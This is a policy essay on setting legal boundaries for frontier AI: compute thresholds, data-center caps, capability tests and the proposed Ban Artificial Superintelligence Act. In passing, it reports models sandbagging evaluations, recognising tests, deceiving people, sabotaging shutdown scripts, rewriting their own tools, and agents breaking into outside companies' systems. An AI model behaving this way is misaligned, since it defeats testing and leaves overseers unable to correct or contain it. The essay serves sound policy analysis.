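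No line passes every test. The recombinant DNA system did best, mainly because it sorted experiments by what scientists put into them and gave officials a way to relax the limits. The pathogen policy does worst on visibility and agreement because it relies most on describing the danger itself. The old list missed some of that danger, so these results don't show that governments should have kept it. A better design might combine a short list of forbidden experiments with a review of similar ones, although researchers would still have to guess about borderline cases.

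### Where the comparison with AI fails

The recombinant DNA pause came before anyone could profit from the research. Berg and colleagues noted in 1975 that the new methods had no practical application yet. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter calling for the pause, helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, after scientists had agreed on the main limits. AI developers already sell what their research produces, and they don't depend on public grants as Berg did, so a boundary on frontier AI would need legal force from the start.

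Asilomar also worked because a large share of the field could fit in one building. At a fiftieth anniversary meeting in 2025, one participant said that cheap, widespread tools made another such agreement hard to imagine (Central Florida Public Media, *50 years after a seminal conference big questions about biotechnology remain*, 2025). Frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers, so in this respect it is closer to the biology of 1975 than to biology today, but those developers are commercial rivals based in more than one country.

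Dual use, where the same work can help or harm, is a bigger difficulty. A ban on mirror bacteria that started at the living cell would leave nearly all the useful work on mirror molecules alone. A frontier model's useful and dangerous abilities come in the same file, so banning the model for its dangerous abilities means losing the useful ones too. Pathogen research has the same problem to a lesser degree, because experiments that show how a virus might spread can also help people prepare a vaccine. Governments have had more trouble drawing a line in pathogen research than in any other field.

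Biologists could study a gene in a bacterium deliberately weakened so that it would die outside the laboratory, and still learn what they wanted to know. AI researchers have no equivalent. They have to study the capable model itself and rely on its containment, which failed at OpenAI in July 2026.

AI training also has no equivalent of the primitive streak, because no visible change marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous. Embryos are at about the same stage on day 14 in every laboratory, but two models that have trained for 14 days can differ enormously. The nearest thing to a day count is training compute. Inspectors can measure it, but like the 10-liter limit, it is only a proxy for danger.

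## Boundaries set by computing power

Most laws and proposals that draw a line within frontier AI base it on the amount of training compute. A developer can estimate this before training starts because it depends mainly on how many parameters (weights) the model will have and how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it will train on, both of which the developer has to choose anyway.

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

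The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token, with about two used to make a prediction and about four to work out how the weights should change. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, about the size of Meta's Llama-3 70B, therefore takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Inspectors can check the result against the hardware used. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one A100, an older Nvidia chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. The run in the example would occupy 3,300 of these chips for at least ten weeks, and probably closer to twenty, since chips rarely run at full speed. To hide a large run, a developer would have to falsify its hardware records as well as its description of the model.

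### The lines in law and in proposals

The European Union sets two thresholds for the computing power used in training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. Its developer must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 51 of the European Union's *AI Act* presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which brings heavier duties for systemic risk. The developer can contest this presumption before the Commission, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in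 *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

California's SB 53 imposes reporting duties starting at 10²⁶ operations. S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, uses the same threshold, according to Congress Docket. The bill would require developers to join a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. A company could not release a covered system without taking part, but the system would not have to pass the tests, so the bill is closer to a very strict disclosure law than to a license. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent framework.

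The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, proposes much lower limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. MIRI's researchers chose low limits because nobody knows the scale at which training becomes dangerous.

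| Line (FLOP) | Source | What it triggers | The 6.3 × 10²⁴ example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI's draft | Approval and monitoring | 630 times the line |
| 10²³ | EU guidelines | Documentation and copyright duties | 63 times the line |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's draft | Ban on the training run | 6.3 times the line |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify, evaluate, reduce risks and secure the model | 63% of the line |
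| 10²⁶ | SB 53 | Safety reports, with more duties for large developers | 6.3% of the line |
| 10²⁶ | S. 2938 | Compulsory federal testing program | 6.3% of the line |

So the same model would be illegal to train under MIRI's draft but too small to be covered by California's rules. The draft's ban would also have covered the training of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP). People could still use both models, because the draft restricts new training but leaves existing models available.

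Outsiders can only estimate which models exceed the higher thresholds, because many developers don't publish their training compute. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that it could not rule out. It listed xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP) and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4 as above 10²⁶. When a developer had disclosed too little, Epoch often estimated compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

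The number of models above compute thresholds is rising quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 (plausibly between 10 and 80) and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

### Why regulators count operations

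Compute does well on two of the five tests of clarity, because developers can see the line before they cross it and two inspectors with the same records should agree. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives the first of these advantages as the main reason that laws rely on compute. Heim and Koessler add that a cloud company can confirm how much computing power a customer used without revealing the customer's secrets. Compute is also expensive, so a high line doesn't affect students and most startups.

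Limits on large training runs are also easier to enforce because these runs need large sites. Barnett writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few data centers, and a handful of factories make virtually all the best chips. A government looking for secret training runs would have far fewer places to search than one looking for secret biology experiments.

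Compute is a poor measure of danger. Epoch found no biology models above 10²⁵ FLOP, although a specialized one could be dangerous well below that threshold. It thought the video generators Sora and Veo probably exceeded the threshold, but video generators don't raise fears of cyberattacks on power grids. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use compute only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. This is sensible because a developer whose model is flagged by mistake would only have to do some tests and paperwork, whereas the same mistake under a ban would stop the project.

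### How a fixed line decays

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, through better algorithms and data. If efficiency triples every year, it rises 27-fold in three years. A model that once needed 10²⁶ FLOP would then need only 3.7 × 10²⁴, which is below both California's threshold and the EU's upper one.

A yearly tripling is close to the older measurements. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain each year. The paper also uses a newer figure of 3.22 for open models (90% confidence interval 1.54 to 6.75), but this is based on the falling price of running models rather than the cost of training them.

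Recent estimates for training are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that, among models from 2023 to 2025, the least compute used to reach a given score fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on the averaging method. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of 10-fold a year, including post-training, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

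| Yearly gain | Basis | What 10²⁶ FLOP matches after three years | What a 10²⁶ FLOP model needs after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Illustration | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 10²⁹ | 10²³ |
| 16 | MIRI, lower figure | 4.1 × 10²⁹ | 2.4 × 10²² |
| 60 | MIRI, higher figure | 2.2 × 10³¹ | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

Epoch's rate is probably the best one to use, since it is recent and takes the other studies into account. Reaching 10²³ FLOP takes little hardware. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an example from the Commission's guidelines that equates 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips with 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At that speed, 16 H100s would perform 10²³ operations in about five months. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025 and are the most that MIRI's draft would let anyone keep outside a monitored site.

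This is an extrapolation, and it could easily be too alarming. Epoch's review calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and describes experiments in which larger runs gained more. Replacing an older type of network with a transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. If most gains work like this, someone with 16 chips will get much less from them than a frontier company does. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, also found that the decay is uneven. On four of six benchmarks, earlier models' scores predicted well the best scores that later models could reach with the same pre-training compute, but in mathematics the attainable score kept rising.

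A cap might also change the direction of research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were building ever larger ones. Under a lasting limit, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs. A cap could therefore slow the decay at first and speed it up later.

Meanwhile, the largest models are moving further above any fixed threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the compute behind them has grown about fivefold a year. After three years at that rate, a threshold that once covered only the largest models would also cover models using 1/125 as much compute as the new largest. This is a reason to raise the threshold as more ordinary models cross it, even though efficiency gains are a reason to lower it.

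The EU has already had trouble updating its threshold. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend it when technology makes that necessary. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed to raise it to spare local firms. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

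The more serious problem for a ban is how long it would last. Suppose a government could find the dangerous level of computing power and set its cap at a tenth of that level. The margin would last about two years if efficiency tripled annually, one year at Epoch's rate, and less than seven months at MIRI's higher figure. Barnett, like Scher and colleagues, would therefore restrict research that makes training more efficient. Barnett thinks some such restriction would probably be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months, and suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work.

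Restricting research on training algorithms would give up much of the appeal of compute limits, which let a government monitor machines without restricting ideas. A better training algorithm is the kind of result that scientists have the strongest right to publish. A short pause could rely on a compute cap alone, but a cap meant to last for decades would probably need controls on research that US courts might well strike down.

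### Distillation, reinforcement learning and longer answers

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, is a particularly easy way to stay under a compute threshold. Epoch's review gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capabilities using 3% of its training compute. Distillation can't advance the frontier on its own because it requires an existing larger model, but it lets other developers reach a level of capability that someone else has already achieved.

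Laws can respond by counting more of the computation used to develop a model. In an annex to its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) tells developers to include fine-tuning and the generation of private training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps only the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. Safety tests don't count, which is wise because a developer could otherwise stay under the threshold by testing less. The Commission also excludes the computation used to generate data that anyone can download, so a developer could lower its total by publishing its data, though this would also help its rivals.

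Modified models are another weak point. The Commission normally treats a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the company could use almost 10²⁵ FLOP to improve it without becoming a provider, although a new model trained from scratch with slightly over 10²⁵ FLOP would face the systemic-risk duties.

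Reinforcement learning has made it more important to count post-training compute. Heim and Koessler wanted to leave it out, partly because in 2024 post-training usually took about 1% of the pre-training compute, and at most about 14% in the language models they knew of. But GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Epoch's mid-2025 list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If that rough estimate is right, GPT-5 fell below the 10²⁶ line even with its reinforcement learning included.

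Training thresholds don't include the computation a model uses when it answers. Reasoning models do better when they work longer on a problem, so a model that seems harmless in a short test may be capable of more in a longer run. Barnett points out that only large clusters might be able to supply a dangerous amount of this computation, and inspectors would already be watching those. This is somewhat reassuring about lone criminals, but much less so about the companies and governments that own the clusters.

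A frontier model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few. A compute limit therefore has to work before training finishes. Once someone has copied a dangerous model, inspectors would have to find every small cluster that could run it.

### Limits on the machines

Some proposals limit computing hardware regardless of what people run on it. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Sanders introduced in March, would pause construction of any site used to develop or run AI models at scale. It would also cover any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or racks that can each draw at least 20 kilowatts, whatever the owner does there. A scientific supercomputer could easily meet this definition.

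The 20-megawatt figure roughly matches the training thresholds in scale. If each H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, a 20-megawatt site holds about 14,000 and could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five and a half months. A one-gigawatt site could do it in less than four days. But the bill lets existing sites keep operating, so it would slow the growth of training runs without capping their size.

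The bill's conditions for ending the moratorium also cover much more than dangerous AI. Congress would have to require federal approval of AI products, prevent AI from displacing workers, keep data centers from raising electricity bills, give local communities a veto and guarantee union jobs. A dispute over electricity prices could therefore prolong the pause for reasons unrelated to the risk of extinction. The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws.

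Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes a simpler limit, in which the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of new data centers each may build. It compares verification to nuclear inspections, with declared sites, a chip inventory and short-notice visits. Gigawatt data centers are easier to find than uranium enrichment plants because satellites can detect the buildings and their heat. The essay admits that the limit is coarse, but argues that it would still cause a significant delay because AI systems will need enormous new capacity to improve themselves.

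There is a good argument for limiting computing capacity as well as training. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which such growth continues. At the start, a country that cheats needs 12 months to catch up with the frozen frontier. Two years later it needs less than six, because it has more chips, so the other side has less time to notice and respond. In Gan's main example, voluntary cooperation stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. The inputs are illustrative, so the dates mean little, but a cap on new capacity would slow the growth in chips that shortens the catch-up time.

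Developers could try to escape a limit on large sites by spreading one training run over many small ones. MIRI's draft addresses this with its limit of 16 H100s. If methods for distributed training improved, Barnett would consider limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the permitted size further, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Each step would extend monitoring further toward ordinary businesses and universities.

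The main objection to capping capacity is that it stops harmless uses too. The same chips can run a hospital's diagnostic software or train a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta probably used less than half. Much of that goes to answering customers' questions, so frontier research uses an even smaller share. If capacity became scarce, the richest developers could outbid everyone else, and the harmless uses might shrink first.

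Supporters can reply that a cap on new sites takes nothing away from anyone, and that better software will get more out of existing chips. Continuations also argues that businesses are years from making full use of current models. These arguments are a reasonable defense of a cap lasting a year or two, but they weaken with time, because a hospital that wants to use AI in 2030 would have to compete for a supply of chips fixed years earlier.

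Monitoring the chips while letting them work would avoid much of this loss. Inspectors would check that large clusters were running existing models or approved training, and companies could keep building. The monitoring would have to distinguish training from other work without exposing trade secrets, and rival governments would have to trust it. If they didn't, Barnett expects that they might have to switch the chips off as a last resort and let each other's inspectors confirm it, which would also stop the harmless uses.

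## Boundaries set by what a system can do

Limits on computing power stop harmless work because they apply regardless of what a model can do. A law could instead draw its line at an ability, such as breaking into well-defended computers. It would then restrict a small model with that ability but not an enormous video generator without it. The law could forbid the ability outright or gate it, which means letting the work continue once the developer has met a condition, such as better security. A capability threshold is the level of measured ability at which either kind of rule begins.

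The federal government's voluntary testing framework already selects models by their hacking ability. Anthropic wants Congress to make testing compulsory, and two members of Congress want to ban some abilities.

### How to test for a dangerous ability

When a law names an ability, testers have to turn it into tasks with a pass mark. For hacking, they can build a copy of a company's network, hide a piece of data in it, and count how often the model retrieves the data. Nobody can safely run the real task for biological weapons, so testers use substitutes. They might ask the model exam questions about laboratory work, or compare two groups of novices planning a harmless procedure, one with the model's help and one with only the internet. The difference between the two groups' results is called uplift.

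The tester also has to try hard to bring the ability out, a process researchers call elicitation. This means turning off the model's refusals, giving it good tools, allowing many attempts, and perhaps training it a little on similar tasks. Without these steps, the test measures what an ordinary customer would get from the model, not what a determined thief could get, which is the risk the law is meant to address.

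How little a failed test proves depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task once in every 1,000 attempts. A test of 100 attempts has only about a 10% chance of producing even one success, while a criminal who tries 10,000 times is almost certain to get one. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

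If a system fails a task n times in a row, a tester can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 3/n, a rule of thumb statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 straight failures, which is impractical for a hacking exercise that lasts hours. Even then, the result would apply only to that task with those tools.

The formula also assumes that the model performs as well as it can when tested. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found in 2024 that several models deliberately did worse at arithmetic after reading that a high score would cause their developer to remove the skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Testers can partly counter deliberate underperformance by briefly training the model on correct examples, which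 often restores a hidden skill, at least in experiments where researchers hid the skill on purpose. A model that recognizes a test can also look worse than it is, as may have happened when Anthropic reran its own break-in with newer models.

A law therefore can't fairly require a developer to prove that its model lacks an ability. It could instead require independent testers to put a set amount of serious effort into bringing the ability out, and let the developer proceed if they fail.

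### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most ambitious American attempt to legislate limits on what AI systems can do is S. 5493, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on September 3, 2026, and introduced on September 23. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. He describes superintelligence as "an artificial mind smarter than any human" that could operate beyond human control.

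The bill would make it illegal to build or deploy superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It defines superintelligence as a system that either exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The law's comparison with human performance does not specify which humans. The leading models already know more law, medicine and programming than the average adult, but they do less well against the best specialist in each field. There are exceptions, since models have matched professionals in forecasting and settled questions in mathematics that specialists could not. A court would also have to decide how to count domains, because "most" is unclear without a list. Skill at programming would count once if programming is a single domain, but three times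 if debugging, code review and database design are listed separately.

An earlier draft was broader. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar published with the announcement, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. If the standard were an average adult, that wording would plainly have covered models already on sale. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its model Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, a term often used for AI that equals human reasoning. The change to "exceeds" and "most" was therefore important, though a prosecutor could still argue that the best current models qualify.

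The definition based on disempowering humanity matches the danger much more closely, but nobody could test for it directly. Testers can measure separate skills, such as hacking, persuasion and the ability to copy itself to other machines, but experts who agreed on every result could still disagree about whether a system could combine them. A system that had this ability might also be able to fool or overpower the people testing it. The sponsors' summary gave "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as an example, but "undermining" could also describe what a good propaganda tool does.

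The bill would restrict systems by training computation as well as ability. It would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, the figure the European Union uses for systemic risk. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department, advised by a board of experts, would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycles and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

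Making the end of the pause depend on staffing is a strange choice. A president who disliked the law could prolong the pause by leaving jobs empty, while one who wanted to end the pause could fill them quickly and issue minimal rules. The current administration opposes most AI regulation, but if Congress managed to pass the bill over its objections, obstructing the law by not filling the jobs would keep the pause in force.

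Under Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, people who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could lose the right to do business, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty" (Common Dreams). The bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, where lawmakers have struggled to agree even on much weaker rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

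### Which current models would be illegal

The bill also bans systems well short of superintelligence if they show a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, the bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and then lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six, and deployment includes a company's internal use.

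The first of the six characteristics is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call names three more: deceiving humans, modifying the system's own functions, and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The sixth appears to be resisting shutdown, because *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, gives "subverting shutdown commands" as an example of an ability the bill would ban. The table applies each characteristic to AI as it stood in December 2026.

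| Characteristic | Evidence from existing systems | What a court would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Models write most of the code at major AI companies | How much of the process a system must automate |
| Hacking | OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have broken into outside companies' systems | Whether safeguards on the public version make a difference |
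| Helping to design weapons of mass destruction | Scientists have used AI to create new viruses | How much help counts, and to whom |
| Deceiving humans | Agents have disguised what they were doing and invented fictitious people | Whether bluffing or acting a part on request counts |
| Modifying its own functions | Agents can rewrite their own instructions and tools | Whether the system has to change its weights |
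| Resisting shutdown | Models have sabotaged shutdown scripts in staged tests | Whether behavior in an artificial test counts |

Read literally, the list would make the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic illegal today. The evidence is clearest on hacking, where there have been real break-ins. On research, Reason cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Reason concedes that people could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating, but points out that "automate" has no such qualifier. The sponsors say in their own press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Google's best models can do much of the same work, and they would also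 be hard to defend because the bill doesn't require an incident.

According to Reason, the ban on precursors has no minimum size, so it could reach far beyond frontier companies. It could cover Pluribus, a 2019 poker program that cost less than $150 to train, because Pluribus learned to bluff professional players, which is a form of deceiving humans. The bill also bans possession, so someone who had downloaded a public model that was good at finding software flaws could be committing a crime by keeping it.

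A judge could avoid the silliest results by requiring that the trait actually "could lead to" superintelligence. Pluribus would then be legal, because skill at poker couldn't. Courts often read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favor, which makes this reading more likely. It wouldn't help a frontier developer much, because automating AI research is about the most plausible route to superintelligence anyone has described. If the judge instead treated the six traits as examples, "could lead to" would also cover unlisted ones, such as a better memory or fewer mistakes in long tasks.

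Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. The sponsors also expect the new department to license advanced AI, which implies that they don't want to outlaw every frontier model permanently. Presumably they expect developers to remove the forbidden traits. But finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether someone wants to fix the flaw or exploit it. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, which leaves the skill in place.

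What the law prohibits therefore depends on the meaning of "display". If a system that refuses to hack doesn't count as displaying the ability, a public chatbot that refuses is legal, but the same chatbot with its refusals turned off is not. Testers need that second version to measure the danger. OpenAI was running such a test when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so the law's supporters might welcome an end to this kind of testing. But without an exception for authorized testing, the law would punish developers for running the only tests that could show whether they were complying with it.

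### Reckless developers and lost benefits

Reason objects that the bill punishes people for what a system could do instead of for harm it has done. It does, but so do many other laws. Casar has compared the 20-year sentence to the penalty for building a nuclear weapon without authorization, and no one thinks the government should wait for such a weapon to go off. The comparison is weaker on fair warning, because nobody builds a nuclear weapon by accident, while a developer could easily produce a listed trait when trying to make a better search tool. By the time a test reveals a precursor, the company has already developed the system and possesses it.

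This strengthens Reason's complaint that the penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, a person is usually reckless if they know about a substantial risk and take it without good reason. Every frontier developer knows that its next model may be better at hacking than the last. If that model displays a listed trait, the people who approved the training run could face prison for a result they did not intend.

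However, the law has good reason to cover recklessness. If it punished only deliberate violations, it would reward developers for avoiding tests, since a company that never looked for a dangerous ability could honestly say it had not meant to create one. Congress could preserve the incentive to test and still give fair warning by defining the traits with published tests and giving developers a short time to report, lock away, or delete a model that failed them. Recklessness is hard to judge under the present wording because a developer can't estimate its chance of crossing a line that nobody can locate. Reason notes, for instance, that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. Casar has since called for a narrower bill aimed at that process.

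Daniel Castro of ITIF objects to the bill mainly because it would sacrifice benefits he considers already tangible. Supporters reply that a superintelligence is not worth the risk. According to Cappelletti, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks it could turn out very well or very badly, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and was speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Their endorsements are striking because the bill would directly restrict their employers, but two employees may not be representative of the industry.

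The two sides are partly arguing about different clauses, the ban on superintelligence and the list of precursors. The tangible benefits Castro cites come from systems that exist or soon will, and a ban on superintelligence alone would leave most of those systems legal. The supporters therefore have the better argument on that clause, at least if ordinary AI can eventually deliver a good share of the same cures. Castro's objection is much stronger against the list of precursors, because a model that can help design a vaccine probably has enough biological knowledge to help design a weapon, and one that can run a physics experiment can probably run some AI experiments too.

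Castro also warns that China would carry on. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would make it US policy to seek such agreements and to use export controls, but the pause wouldn't depend on either. The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal between the United States and China, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

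### Other places to draw the line

Britain has a similar bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which aims to prevent superintelligence in Britain "and beyond". Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, connects both bills to a growing fear that powerful systems will escape human control. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the risk of extinction from AI, drafted the British bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). British law can hardly prevent superintelligence in other countries alone, but the bill would affect at least one frontier developer, Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

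The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, sets its line considerably later than the American bill, at AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A system could beat most professionals at most things and still fall short of that. The statement calls for a prohibition until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that people can build such a system safely and controllably. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Republican strategist Steve Bannon. It makes clear what they want, but it includes no tests, agency or penalties, so no inspector could enforce it as written. Those omissions are partly why people with such different politics could agree on it.

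The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asks governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" prohibitions by the end of 2026. They had not done so by early December. It suggests prohibiting some uses, such as letting AI control nuclear weapons, and some behaviors, such as a system copying itself without human authorization. A ban on unauthorized copying restricts useful systems less than a ban on the ability to copy, because a model that could copy itself but never did would stay legal. However, inspectors may see the violation only after the copy has escaped.

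AI companies have set their own capability thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, sets two levels for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. At "High", a model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI promises safeguards before release. At "Critical", a model could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI promises safeguards during development as well. Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" and runs tests designed to give warning before a model reaches one.

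These frameworks are more precise than the Sanders and Casar bill, and the companies can revise them quickly, which is both a strength and a weakness. In 2023 Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to stop even if its rivals did not, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little. Meta and OpenAI have also said they would stop developing systems they could not make safe. Sanders and Casar say that none of the three companies has taken meaningful steps to back up its words. This is a little harsh, since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work after the July 2026 break-ins, but each company decided for itself what to pause and when to resume.

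California's SB 53 gives these promises some legal force by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A company can still rewrite a threshold it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

| Proposal | Where the line falls | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Far better than all humans at nearly every cognitive task | Prohibition until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
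| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, main ban | Better than humans in most domains or tasks, or able to disempower humanity | Permanent ban |
| The same bill, precursors | Any one listed trait | Ban on developing, possessing, funding or deploying the system |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Particular uses and behaviors | Prohibition by international agreement |
| OpenAI's framework, Critical level | New routes to severe harm | Development stops until safeguards are ready |

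### Too late or too early

A ban that began at superintelligence would leave almost all useful AI unrestricted, but officials might not learn that a system had crossed the line until it was too late to act. The developer might find out only after training, when it already had a finished model. If that model could escape its containment or deceive its testers, the ban would first apply when people were least able to enforce it.

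Setting the line earlier leaves a margin for error, but it also bans models that are not yet dangerous, for a period that can be estimated. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every six months, and developers test for it every six months. A model just below the line at one test could have twice the ability by the next, so the line has to sit at half the dangerous level. If poor elicitation hides half of what a model can do, the line has to drop again, to a quarter. Models reach that level a year before they reach the dangerous one, and the law would ban every model above the line during that year.

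More frequent tests and better elicitation would shrink the margin. Developers can test a model at several points during training instead of only at the end, and the law could require this. Sudden jumps in ability are harder to deal with. If a new training method quadrupled the ability between two tests, a line at half the dangerous level would fail, and the people who set it would have no warning that it was too high.

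The precursors in the American bill leave such a wide margin that the best existing models are already inside it. A wide margin would do little harm if crossing the line only meant tighter security and an outside test, because a mistake would cost the developer some money and delay it by a few weeks. It is much more harmful under this bill, because the sponsors have attached their harshest penalties, prison and the end of the company, to their earliest and vaguest line.

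Congress could also restrict only systems that combine several abilities. Many useful systems can find software flaws, and many can work for days without help, but a system that can also copy itself to outside machines and resist shutdown is much closer to one that people can't stop. A rule that covered only systems with all four abilities would spare most products on sale today. It would also give developers an incentive to split the abilities among several models that work as a team, so the test would have to cover the whole team.

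## Boundaries on AI that improves AI

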